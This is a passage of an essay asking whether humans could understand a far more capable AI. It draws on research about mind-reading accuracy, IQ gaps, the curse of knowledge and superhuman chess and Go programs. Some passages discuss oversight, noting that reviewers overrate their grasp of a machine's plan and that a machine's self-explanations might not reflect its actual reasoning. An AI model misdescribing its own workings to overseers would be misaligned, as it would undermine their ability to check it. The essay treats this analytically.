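Someone who picked numbers at random would get about three right. Asking nearly doubled the score compared with any strategy. People who asked about everything still missed more than half, because they heard the answers in words and had to convert them to numbers, but on average they were off by less than one point. The difference in score between the first two rows could be due to chance, although the people who imagined were reliably further from the correct numbers.

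Asking about half the statements improved predictions for those statements but not for the others. Eyal and colleagues used unrelated statements, so the answer to one didn't help predict the others. In ordinary life, a person's opinions are more connected.

The right-hand column may be the most worrying for anyone who has to oversee another mind, because everyone was far too confident. Those who had asked were barely more confident than those who had guessed, and the number of answers people thought they had right barely predicted the number they did have right. The psychologist Nicholas Epley, one of the three researchers, told University of Chicago Magazine that married couples predict each other's thoughts slightly better than chance but believe they do much better. *Through a looking glass darkly* similarly concludes that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective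 method. So a reviewer's feeling that she understands a machine's plan is weak evidence that she does.

### The tune in the tapper's head

People who explain things also misjudge how well others understand them. Elizabeth Newton showed this with a game for her doctorate in psychology at Stanford in 1990. One person tapped the rhythm of a well-known song, such as "Happy Birthday to You", and another tried to name it. According to *Tappers and Listeners*, tappers predicted that listeners would get the song right half the time, but listeners did so only 2.5 per cent of the time. The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners* puts the total at 120 songs, so listeners recognised only three. The study is best known from such retellings, and the size of the gap matters more than the exact figures.

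A person who taps out a song usually hears the melody in her head, so the taps sound to her like part of the tune, while the listener hears only knocks. He almost certainly knows the song and could sing it if she named it, so his ability to understand isn't the problem. The taps don't contain enough information, and the tapper can't easily notice this because she supplies the rest herself.

The same thing happens with written language. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005), based on five experiments, found that people overestimate how well they communicate by e-mail. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, reported that people could tell whether a message was sarcastic or sincere about 75 per cent of the time when they heard it spoken, but only 50 per cent of the time when they read it in an e-mail, no better than chance.

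A machine that knew far more than we do could make the tapper's mistake on a larger scale, leaving out steps it considered too obvious to mention. People would then find its explanation baffling even if they could have followed every missing step. Asking listeners whether they understood would be a poor test, because the couples were also wrong about how well they had done. A better test is to have listeners do something that requires the idea, such as singing the next line of the song.

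### When people are wrong about themselves

All these scores use one person's own report as the correct answer. Hall and Schmid Mast warn that someone watching a recording of herself may partly reconstruct her thoughts from what she hears herself say. The test would then exaggerate the importance of words, because the speaker and the guesser would both be using them.

People are also often wrong about why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. About 40 per cent chose the rightmost pair and only 12 per cent the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it could have affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little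 direct access to the causes of their judgements and instead offer whatever cause seems plausible, much as an onlooker would.

The example proves somewhat less than that, because shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and settled on the last pair because it was at least as good as the others. In that case the position of the stockings affected the choice without being anyone's reason for it. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people can often report *what* they are thinking, as opposed to what caused it. Ickes asks only for people's thoughts, so this criticism applies less to his method than it would to a test of people's motives.

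In 2005 the cognitive scientists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed that people can be led to explain choices they did not make. They gave 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on three of these they used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected one instead. People noticed only about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, or roughly a quarter if we count people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. The rest gave reasons for a choice they had not made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

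Johansson and Hall named the effect choice blindness. Critics have pointed out that nothing depended on the choice and that many participants may have had only a weak preference. Some may have noticed the swap and been too polite to accuse the experimenter. The explanations may also show poor memory rather than poor self-knowledge, since people can sincerely describe what is attractive about the photograph in front of them. A 2013 study by Claire Petitmengin and colleagues suggests that the blindness is not fixed. Participants detected about 80 per cent of the swaps when an interviewer first helped them recall in detail how they had chosen.

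The design of these experiments limits what we can conclude from the success of asking. In the study of couples, the partner who answered the questions also supplied the ratings that counted as correct. If she was wrong about her own tastes, a partner who repeated her mistake would still have been scored as accurate. Eyal and colleagues acknowledge that people explain their own mental processes poorly, but add that what people say about their conscious beliefs and attitudes is still the best predictor of what they will do. The experiments did not test whether AI systems describe their own workings more reliably than people do.

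A person's sincere explanation of a decision may be easy to follow and still not describe what produced it. People encounter this constantly, but they rarely call one another unintelligible because of it. They rely on predicting what others will do and on reasons that are good enough to argue about.

### Guessing what others will guess

People sometimes have to reason about someone who is reasoning about them. Economists study this with a guessing game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins.

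If the other players choose at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is two thirds of that, or about 33. But if everyone else works this out and chooses 33, the best guess is 22. One more step gives 15, another gives 10, and so on towards 0. If everyone chose 0, nobody could do better by changing.

Real players don't go that far. When the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran the game in the early 1990s, the average first guess was about 37, many guesses fell near 33 and 22, and nobody chose 0. In 2005 the Danish newspaper *Politiken* played it with more than 19,000 readers, and the winning number was 21.6.

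Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong (2004) used results from many games to estimate how many steps of reasoning people take. In their model, a player who takes no steps guesses at random. Each of the other players assumes that everyone else takes fewer steps, and estimates how common each kind of player is. An average of about 1.5 steps fitted many of the games well. With that average, the model predicts that 22 per cent of players take no steps, 33 per cent take one, 25 per cent take two, 13 per cent take three and 7 per cent take four or more.

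These figures give the model's predictions for the guessing game. One-step players guess about 33. Two-step players assume the others are random guessers and one-step players in the ratio 2 to 3, so they expect an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guess about 27. Three-step players guess about 24, and four-step players about 23. The average guess is about 33.5, so the winning number is about 22. A player who reasons all the way to 0 does much worse than one who stops after three or four steps.

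A low number of steps therefore doesn't have to mean low ability. A player who could take ten steps would be unwise to do so against people who take one or two, because winning depends on estimating how far the others will go. In experiments by Marina Agranov and colleagues (2012), undergraduates guessed lower numbers when they believed they were playing against economics graduate students.

If a person played this game against a hundred perfect reasoners, all of whom knew that everyone else was one too, she should guess 0. She would find their guesses easier to predict than those of a hundred strangers, because the game has a solution that she can find for herself. A perfect player of noughts and crosses is predictable for the same reason. She couldn't predict the reasoners' answers this way on a problem she couldn't solve.

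### "She thinks that he thinks"

A sentence such as "Ann thinks that Ben believes that Carol wants Dan to know that Eve is angry" has five levels, one for each person's state of mind. In 1998 Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall had students read short stories about social situations and answer questions about what the characters thought about one another's thoughts. The students did fairly well up to the fourth level but got more than half the questions wrong at the fifth. They did much better on questions about similarly long chains of events, so length alone did not explain the drop. The results seemed to show a sharp limit to human understanding.

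Cathleen O'Grady and colleagues (2015) doubted this. They wrote stories with up to seven levels. Some participants watched actors act out the scenes, while others heard a narrator describe who thought what. Participants could follow seven levels in both forms, though the acted scenes seemed easier. An audience watching a comedy can see that a wife is only pretending not to know about the surprise party, but the same situation is hard to follow in a sentence full of "thinks that".

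The newer result may overstate people's ability. Robert Wilson and colleagues (2023) argued that earlier tests sometimes let people find the right answer without keeping track of every level. When they revised the questions to prevent this, the proportion of correct answers at the fifth level fell from 80 to 17 per cent. Modest payments for accuracy made no difference. In a second experiment, larger payments, plenty of time and help with a strategy for working through the levels raised the proportion from 15 to 45 per cent.

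People can manage either fewer than five levels or at least seven, depending on how researchers ask. A steep drop on one test doesn't show where a permanent limit lies, because some of the drop disappears when people get a better method or presentation. But even with money and help, most answers at the fifth level were wrong. A machine that reliably kept track of ten levels in a negotiation would do something hardly anyone could do unaided, although each level would be an ordinary thought about what one person believes or wants. Someone could write these thoughts down and check them one at a time if the negotiation lasted long enough.

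## Understanding between people of unequal or different abilities

Most of the people in those experiments were of similar ability, and many were students. Much of the appeal of the degrees view comes from everyday life, where people of unequal ability can usually understand each other at least in part. A patient who could never have diagnosed herself can usually follow her doctor's explanation of an inflamed appendix, and a weak student learns something from a brilliant lecture.

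The analogy between people and superintelligent machines has three steps. First, people differ a good deal in intellectual ability. Second, a less able person usually understands part of what a more able person is thinking, and that part shrinks gradually as the gap widens. Third, a superintelligence would continue this pattern. The first step is safe, though everyday examples can mislead. A doctor understands more medicine than a patient because of years of training, and the patient may be the more intelligent of the two. The second step is harder to establish than it looks, and the third is an extrapolation.

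### The thirty-point "communication range"

According to a claim that circulates online, two people whose IQs differ by more than about 30 points cannot have a meaningful conversation. Test designers set the average IQ at 100 and usually scale scores so that about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115, which makes 30 points two standard deviations. If the claim were true, there would be a gap in ability beyond which even humans could not understand each other, and understanding between people would be a poor analogy for understanding superintelligent machines by degrees.

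People usually credit the idea of a 30-point IQ "communication range" to Leta Hollingworth, an American psychologist who studied exceptionally intelligent children and died in 1939. The pseudonymous science blogger Neuroskeptic (2017), in *The Myth of The 30 IQ Point "Communication Range"*, looked for the source and found that she never used the phrase. She wrote that a child who leads other children must be more intelligent than they are, but not too much more, and that leadership tends to break down when the gap exceeds about 30 points. She offered this as an observation, without data. Towers (1987), in *The Outsiders*, took her to imply that genuine communication becomes impossible beyond some limit. Towers, who was not a psychologist, belonged to several high-IQ societies and published the essay in the journal of one of them.

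Hollingworth doesn't seem to have treated 30 points as a fixed limit, even for leadership. Davidson Institute's *Extreme Precocity* reports her belief that children with IQs above 160 have little chance of becoming popular leaders in an ordinary school, which suggests that a lead of 40 or 50 points did not always prevent a child from leading. She also described an eleven-year-old boy with an IQ near 180 who ran for class president among sixteen-year-olds. When a rival's supporter objected that he still wore knee pants, the boy waved at the wall portrait of George Washington in knee pants. He won by a large majority.

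Her scores also meant something different from an adult's IQ today. She compared a child's performance with what was typical at each age, so a ten-year-old with an IQ of 130 did about as well as an average thirteen-year-old. Children of ten and thirteen can talk to each other well, though the older one may not want to. One of her six-year-olds, with an IQ of 187, had trouble with children of his own age, who didn't know some of his words and resented his attempts to organise their games. But when he tried to join children of about twelve, who were closer to him mentally, they saw him as a baby and turned him away, although they could understand him well enough.

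The 30-point limit is absurd if taken literally, because it would leave about ten of the 66 pairs of people on a jury of twelve unable to discuss the case. The difference between two randomly chosen people's scores has a standard deviation of 15 × √2, or about 21 points, so roughly 16 per cent of pairs are more than 30 points apart. A large gap in intelligence may well make conversation harder, but we can't learn from the 30-point figure where or how it does.

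### Leaders who are too clever

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton built a similar limit into a mathematical theory of leadership in 1985. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, explain the theory and report the first direct test of it. Simonton assumed that people can understand someone more intelligent than themselves only if the gap is at most one standard deviation (16 points on his scale). In his theory, a leader can influence less intelligent people within that gap, while anyone more intelligent than the leader is a potential critic. The best leader is the one whose potential followers most outnumber the potential critics.

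These are the figures for a group with an average IQ of 100:

| Leader's IQ | Less intelligent people who can follow | More intelligent people who may criticise | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 108 | 38% | 31% | 7 |
| 119 | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 140 | 6% | 1% | 5 |

The difference is greatest at 119, about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average. A more intelligent group could follow a more intelligent leader.

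Antonakis and colleagues studied 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. They asked 2,905 subordinates, peers and bosses to rate anonymously how much each manager did things such as inspire people or set a strategy. They also gave managers a 12-minute intelligence test when time allowed, and had complete data for 171. Assuming that the average subordinate had an IQ of about 106, they predicted that ratings would peak when the manager's IQ was 124. Ratings actually peaked at about 120 and fell above that, and the difference from the prediction was small enough to be due to chance.

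The curve appeared for eight of the ten kinds of effective leadership they measured. They had also predicted that raters would find the cleverest managers more neglectful or more inclined to step in only when things went wrong, but raters did not. The falling half of the curve depends on the managers who scored above the peak, who were only about 40 of the 171, judging by the average and spread of the test scores.

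Even if larger studies confirm the curve, it is only indirect evidence about intelligibility, because nobody asked the raters to explain what their manager had said or why. Raters might mark down a manager for seeming aloof or using unfamiliar words, and might approve of one whose plans they had misunderstood. The 16-point limit was an assumption of the theory, and a gradual decline in comprehension could also produce a curve with a peak. Simonton also assumed that leaders don't simplify their message for less intelligent followers, although good teachers do this for their students.

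Antonakis and colleagues stress that highly intelligent leaders may be objectively effective even when people rate them poorly. Among American presidents, estimated intelligence correlates at 0.55 with historians' ratings of performance, yet the brightest presidents entered office with the narrowest margins of victory. Antonakis and colleagues quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb's conclusion that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". People choosing between machines might also prefer those they can understand, which would give developers a reason to make a machine sound simple whether or not its reasoning is simple.

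### Seeing that someone else's work is better

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) examines whether people who are bad at a task can tell when others do it well, which is closer to understanding. In one experiment, 84 Cornell University students took a 20-question grammar test. Some weeks later, the 17 students from the bottom quarter and the 19 from the top quarter returned. Each received five other students' completed tests and estimated how many answers were right.

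The strong students' estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, and the weak students' at 0.37. Weak students misjudged each test by about 3.5 questions, and strong students by just under 2. The weak students did not lower their opinion of their own work after seeing better papers, whereas the strong students realised how well they had done and rated themselves higher. Kruger and Dunning repeat Richard Nisbett's joke that the sooner you noticed his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky was smarter than you, the smarter you were. Ehrlinger (2008) cites one other study in which poor performers were worse at judging other people's answers.

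The weak students still recognised good work to some extent, as we would expect if understanding comes by degrees. But recognising what you can't produce is unusually hard in grammar because, as Kruger and Dunning point out, spotting a correct sentence takes the same knowledge as writing one. Many other tasks, like the colour-blind woman's, come with a separate test. For example, someone who can't pick a lock can still see that the door is open. A proposal to reform a country's pension system is closer to grammar, since judging it takes much of the knowledge needed to write it.

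Their wider and best-known claim is that incompetent people overestimate themselves because they lack the skill to notice their mistakes. In the grammar experiment, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 10th percentile on average but guessed they were at the 61st. Those in the top quarter scored at the 89th and guessed the 70th.

Critics reply that such a pattern can arise even if nobody has any insight into their own ability. If every student guesses the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter will overestimate themselves by 55 points and the top quarter will underestimate themselves by 24, which is very close to what happened. Kruger and Dunning answered a version of this objection by arguing that a purely statistical effect would be equally large at both ends. But the effect will be uneven if people generally think they are above average, as the psychologists Joachim Krueger and Ross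 Mueller argued in 2002. Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman (2006) showed that the pattern depends on the difficulty of the task. When a task feels hard, everyone guesses lower, and the best performers can misjudge their standing the most.

This criticism damages the wider claim, but it concerns people's guesses about themselves. It doesn't explain why weak students marked other people's tests less accurately. That result is limited, though, because it comes from 36 students at one selective university.

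In another experiment, Kruger and Dunning gave 140 students logic puzzles about which cards to turn over to test a rule, then taught half of them the technique from a short packet. The instruction helped the poorest performers see how badly they had done. At least in this case, they could learn enough in about ten minutes to recognise their mistakes.

### Experts who misjudge beginners

More able people misunderstand less able ones too. In *The curse of expertise*, Pamela Hinds (1999) asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long beginners would take to complete a complex task. Those with the most expertise predicted worst. They underestimated the difficulty, and techniques meant to correct this bias did little to help. People with intermediate experience did better, perhaps because they still remembered being confused.

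*The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* describes four experiments in which people studied trivia questions and estimated how many novices would know the answers. What they had learned kept distorting their estimates. Warnings don't seem to help much, since Rüdiger Pohl and Wolfgang Hell found in 1996 that people warned about the bias showed just as much of it.

Economists model the bias with a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, that measures how far a person's estimate of what others believe shifts towards her own belief. Suppose an expert finds 90 per cent of the steps in an argument obvious and a beginner finds only 20 per cent obvious. If *w* is 0.3, the expert will expect the beginner to find 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 20 = 41 per cent obvious, which is 21 points too high. The error is *w* times the gap between them, so it grows with the gap unless *w* falls. The tapper's mistake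 would therefore be worse in a machine far more able than us, though a sufficiently able one might learn to keep *w* near zero by watching where people get lost, as good teachers partly do.

More intelligent people are only slightly better at reading others. Nora Murphy and Judith Hall (2011) combined the results of many studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between people's intelligence and their accuracy in judging others' emotions, traits and similar qualities. At that correlation, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people will be the better judge about 56 per cent of the time.

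That mildly supports the degrees view, since it means being less intelligent is only a small handicap in understanding an ordinary person. But the people the judges read were mostly expressing ordinary feelings. A direct test of the analogy would vary the ability of both the judges and the people they read, and give the more able people something difficult to think about. This would show whether the less able judges lose track gradually or all at once.

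### Different without being better

People also misunderstand one another when neither is more able. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, described what he called the "double empathy problem". Doctors diagnose autism partly by difficulties in social communication, and researchers had mostly looked for the cause of those difficulties in the autistic person. Milton argued that two people who experience the world very differently will each struggle to see things as the other does, and that it is misleading to describe the result as one person's defect.

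Some evidence supports the neglected half of this claim. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reports that non-autistic people have trouble recognising autistic people's facial expressions and overestimate how self-centred they are. Autistic and non-autistic observers each predict the movements of people in their own group more accurately than those of people in the other group. If autistic people merely had less social ability, they would be worse at predicting everyone.

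Catherine Crompton and other colleagues had tested the idea in 2020 by having each person in a chain retell a story to the next and counting how many details survived. Seventy-two adults formed nine chains of eight. Three chains contained only autistic people, three only non-autistic people, and three alternated between the two. The three groups had average IQs within a few points of one another, according to a later analysis of the same sessions, *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions*. The autistic chains passed on the story as well as the non-autistic ones, but the mixed chains lost details faster.

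This looked like strong support for Milton. Crompton and colleagues then set out to confirm it in a study whose methods a journal had approved in advance. They planned 54 chains of six people at universities in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, and 311 people took part. Each chain passed on a fictional story and a factual passage, each scored out of 30.

| | 2020 study | 2025 study |
| --- | --- | --- |
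| People | 72 | 311 |
| Length of each chain | 8 | 6 |
| Sites | 1 | 3 |
| Material | A fictional story | A fictional story and a factual passage |
| Autistic compared with non-autistic chains | No difference | No overall difference |
| Mixed chains compared with the others | Lost details faster | No difference |

The mixed chains did as well as the others. The data for the fictional story were about eight times as likely if the type of chain made no difference as if it did, and the data for the factual passage were 125 times as likely. Unexpectedly, autistic chains lost details of the fictional story slightly faster than non-autistic ones.

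Crompton and colleagues suggest that the second group of participants varied so much in age, gender, ethnicity and other respects that these differences hid the effect of autism. They also wonder whether the younger autistic participants tried harder to behave as non-autistic people expect. A simpler explanation is that the first result was partly luck. One forgetful person near the start of a chain lowers every later score, so three mixed chains are closer to three observations than to 24. The original analysis treated each person's score as a separate observation, but the new one allowed for differences between chains.

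Participants in non-autistic chains reported better rapport than those in mixed chains, although both passed on the same amount of information. People can thus feel less at ease with someone and still take in what she says. Similarly, the people who rated the managers may have disliked a manager whose instructions they understood perfectly well.

Participants only had to retell a passage to one another, whereas in a real conversation they would also have had to interpret hints, jokes and silences. The newer result shows that real differences in how people think and communicate need not stop them from passing on plain information, but it doesn't refute Milton, who was writing about social life in general.

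Every kind of chain lost a good deal of information. The published estimates imply that scores in non-autistic chains fell by about nine points out of 30 between the first person and the sixth. A superintelligent machine might explain itself to the cleverest specialists, who would explain it to other scientists, who would explain it to everyone else. These results suggest that the last person in such a relay would hear rather little of the original explanation, unless she could read the machine's own words or go back and ask questions.

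### From a small range to a large gap

The range of human ability may be too narrow for us to learn much about superintelligence from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, complained that people picture a scale of intelligence with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He argued that the two men would be almost in the same place on a scale that also included mice and superintelligent machines. They have brains of the same design, know what hunger and embarrassment are like, and may speak the same language. When one fails to follow the other, he can fall back on what they share, as Nagel's imaginary people with a mental age of nine can with other adults. There is no guarantee that a machine would share any of these things with us.

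IQ can't measure how far the quality of a superintelligent machine's thought would exceed a person's. A score reflects how rare someone's performance is among people, and the rarest performance among eight billion people corresponds to an IQ of about 195, so an IQ of 1,000 doesn't measure anything.

Even if we had such a scale, data from a short range would tell us little about larger gaps, as an invented example shows. Suppose that listeners follow 90 per cent of a speaker's argument when the gap is one unit, 80 per cent at two units and about 71 per cent at three, and that no two people are further apart than that. If they lose ten percentage points with each further unit, they will follow nothing at a gap of ten. If they lose a ninth of what remains each time, they will still follow 31 per cent. Within the human range, the two rules differ by at most about one percentage point. A third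 rule, in which understanding declines gently up to a gap of five and then collapses, would fit the data equally well.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that machines need not be as foreign as this suggests. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text in large collections of human writing, so they start with our words, examples and ways of arguing. Those collections also include millions of questions from confused beginners and the answers that helped them. This gives a model material for predicting where a reader will get stuck, which Hinds's experts lacked. People can also question the model for as long as they like, which would help as asking helped couples predict each other's opinions.

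How much this helps depends on what makes the machine superior. If it has read everything and combines known ideas faster than anyone else, its reasons will probably use concepts that some human already has. If further training rewards it only for getting results, it may arrive at methods that nobody has written about. It could still describe them in fluent English, but the description might be no more accurate than the shoppers' explanations of why they chose their stockings.

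Shared writing would also help a machine understand people more than it would help people understand the machine. Milton observed that autistic people have had to learn a great deal about non-autistic society to get by in it, while few non-autistic people have needed to learn about them. A machine trained on human writing would likewise have learned much about people. People would know the machine only from their experience with it and its predecessors, and a new model might differ from those they knew.

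## What people have learned from superhuman chess and Go programs

Chess and Go programs surpassed the best humans years ago, so we can learn something from them about larger gaps in ability. Players of both games use Elo ratings, which depend only on who beats whom, so unlike an IQ score, a rating can keep rising past the best human's. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, reports that no human Go player has exceeded 3,900. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned by playing itself, reached 5,185. Every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten, so a lead of 1,285 points means odds of about 1,600 to one. Nobody has checked these odds against people. The program's rating comes from games between programs, because a human would keep losing.

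Games also remove much of the uncertainty about the opponent's goal, because the person and the program follow the same rules, see the same board and play to win. As with Deep Blue, the result is easy to predict, so researchers can study the harder kinds of understanding.

Humans and chess programs share concepts as well as rules. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess without seeing any human games. Yet McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could detect many human chess concepts in its neural network. Presumably any good chess player, human or not, has to keep track of things like whether its king is safe.

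### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't. AlphaZero's network turns each position into long lists of numbers, and the program also searches through possible continuations. They treated a concept as a set of weights, one for each number in one of those lists. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected, then looked for weights, with as many zeros as possible, that gave the preferred line a higher weighted total at every move.

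Suppose the list has only three numbers, which are 4, 1 and 7 after the preferred move and 4, 6 and 2 after the rejected move. A weight of 1 on the third number and 0 on the others gives totals of 7 and 2, so the third number may reflect whatever made the preferred move attractive. One of the two real lists has 16,384 numbers.

This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and quirks of a single position. To favour advanced ideas, the researchers had started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters:

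1. Teachability. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. A useful concept should help the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
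2. Novelty. They tried to rebuild each remaining concept from patterns in the network's response to human games, and again from patterns in its response to AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed another 27.1 per cent.

Out of every 1,000 candidates, then, about 17 would survive both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

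| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. This is encouraging, but the study is very small, and its main text describes no control group, such as grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero games between the two tests. Without one, it is hard to rule out that the players had simply learned to distrust their first instinct and look for something odd. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players of this standard are less prone to it because they look for non-obvious moves all the time.

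In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further up the board, where Black drove it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour exposes Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is normally a bad trade. It works here only because the king is exposed, and White would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

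A club player can follow that explanation, but finding the move is harder. The grandmaster who trained on this concept solved none of four puzzles before training and two of four afterward. Schut and colleagues also admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for the concept have in common, so the grandmaster may have learned to use an idea that nobody can yet put into words.

The teachability filter limits what we can conclude from the study about the threshold view. It removed whatever the student network couldn't learn from a small set of examples, and any ideas that humans can't learn would most likely be among those. The 97.6 per cent of candidates it rejected isn't the share of AlphaZero's knowledge that is beyond us, since many of them were probably familiar or useless. But nobody tried to teach the rejected candidates to people, so the study shows that some superhuman ideas are probably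 learnable, but not how many aren't.

Putting such ideas into words is still difficult, even for other machines. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models to explain why one move was better than another with a yes-or-no test on the resulting positions. A good explanation should also work on positions the model hadn't seen. Claude Fable 5 once proposed checking whether White's queen was on a specific square and Black's on another. This fitted the examples but was equally true of similar positions where White had thrown away the advantage. The model's average score was 3.1 per cent. It rose to 29.6 per cent when the researchers first had the model build up a stock of general ideas, checked against 200,000 positions.

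Fifteen titled players compared the two sorts of explanation across all the models tested and preferred the second in about 60 per cent of 232 judgements, though the margin of error just includes an even split. Press and Golubev point out that their score measures whether an idea separates good positions from bad ones. An explanation could do that perfectly without describing how the chess program chose its move.

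### Did Go professionals understand or copy?

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The following year it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first. Gobet and Sala quote Ke in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (2019) as saying that not a single human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". Strong programs soon became available to everyone, and professionals began to train with them.

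Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured what happened next in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, using more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They had KataGo, a superhuman program, estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after its own best move. They subtracted the difference in percentage points from 100 to score the human move, so a move that gave a 52 per cent chance when KataGo's gave 55 scored 97. They also recorded when each game first departed from every earlier game in the collection.

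The quality of players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began making novel moves earlier in the game. Novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves before the programs appeared, but only about 0.09 points worse afterwards. Ordinary moves improved by 0.60 points over the same period, and novel ones by 1.11.

A player could score better on this measure by memorising the machine's top moves without understanding anything, so Shin and colleagues tested for that in several ways. The improvement remained after they excluded the roughly 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, though players could have memorised few of them, because 99 per cent of games have reached a new sequence by move 21. Players' replies got better too when the opponent had just played a move KataGo would not have chosen.

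These tests are evidence that the professionals' improvement didn't come from memorising particular moves. They are weaker evidence against rules of thumb, since a player might learn from a program that a certain kind of exchange is good and apply it in new positions without knowing why it works. The professionals had got better at producing good moves, but we can't tell from the data how well they understood the reasons for them.

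Other evidence does suggest that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, cites earlier research on Go players in the Korean army, in which those with access to such a program improved significantly and those without it did not. Younger players gained much more than older ones.

Later studies have looked at how professionals play as well as how accurately. *Matilda* (2026) compares two models that predict a player's next move, one of which can also use the results of a search through possible continuations. The search results made no real difference to predictions about amateurs, but they improved predictions about professionals by about the same amount for games from 2014–15 and from 2025. If modern professionals were mostly reciting memorized moves, one might expect that improvement to have changed. But the professional models learned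 from only about 40,000 decisions, so the study could have missed a modest change.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how far the fate of each group of stones depends on what happens elsewhere on the board. Professionals now leave more of these connected fights unresolved than they did before 2016, which brings their games closer to those of the programs. This trend began around 2008, so AlphaGo can't be the whole explanation. Professionals haven't adopted the more superficial habits of the study's mixed set of programs, such as playing far from the previous move. Human errors still rise steadily as the fights accumulate, while the programs' errors seem to stay low, so people have learned to enter positions that they can't handle as well as the programs can.

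Beheim found less change in the opening. Across 118,348 human games since 1600, the mix of first and second moves shifted sharply around 2018 and then went back to changing at its old pace. He suggests that people and programs had been converging anyway. The first two moves are a small part of a game, but this result suggests that Ke Jie may have judged earlier players too harshly.

### Endings that nobody can explain

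The hardest case for the view that superintelligent machines would be understandable by degrees comes from chess endgames, when few pieces remain. A tablebase is a complete record of perfect play for a given set of pieces. To build one, a computer lists every possible position and marks those in which Black is in checkmate. It then marks the positions from which White can move to a marked position, then those where Black can't avoid moving into one, and repeats these two steps until it finds no new positions to mark. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can understand this method and see why its answers must be right.

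A computer's chess moves can be baffling. In ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales (Material)*, Frederic Friedel recalls visiting Garry Kasparov's training camp soon after computers had solved six-piece endings. Some of these endings take more than 200 accurate moves to win, and Friedel calls the play "completely incomprehensible". Kasparov, who had four of the world's best analysts with him, told Friedel that "humans cannot solve these kinds of endings".

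People have done better in endings with fewer pieces. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes a four-piece ending in which the computer held out against grandmasters who should have beaten it. The young Peter Leko, later a world-class player, also failed at first. He then worked out a winning strategy in his head, in bed that night, and played it flawlessly the next morning.

The English grandmaster John Nunn, a mathematician by training, did something similar on a larger scale. In the 1990s he studied the five-piece tables and wrote three books that turned some of his findings into practical advice for players. Players had long believed that a knight could hold out against two bishops in a certain corner formation, but the tables showed that the bishops win, sometimes only after more than 60 moves. Nunn could identify stages and useful formations in endings like this, but long stretches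 of play had no description shorter than the list of moves.

Human intuition can also fail when the right answer is short. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* discusses a composed puzzle meant to end in a draw by stalemate after Black captures a queen. The newest tables revealed two rook moves that win if Black doesn't capture the queen, an option the composer had never considered.

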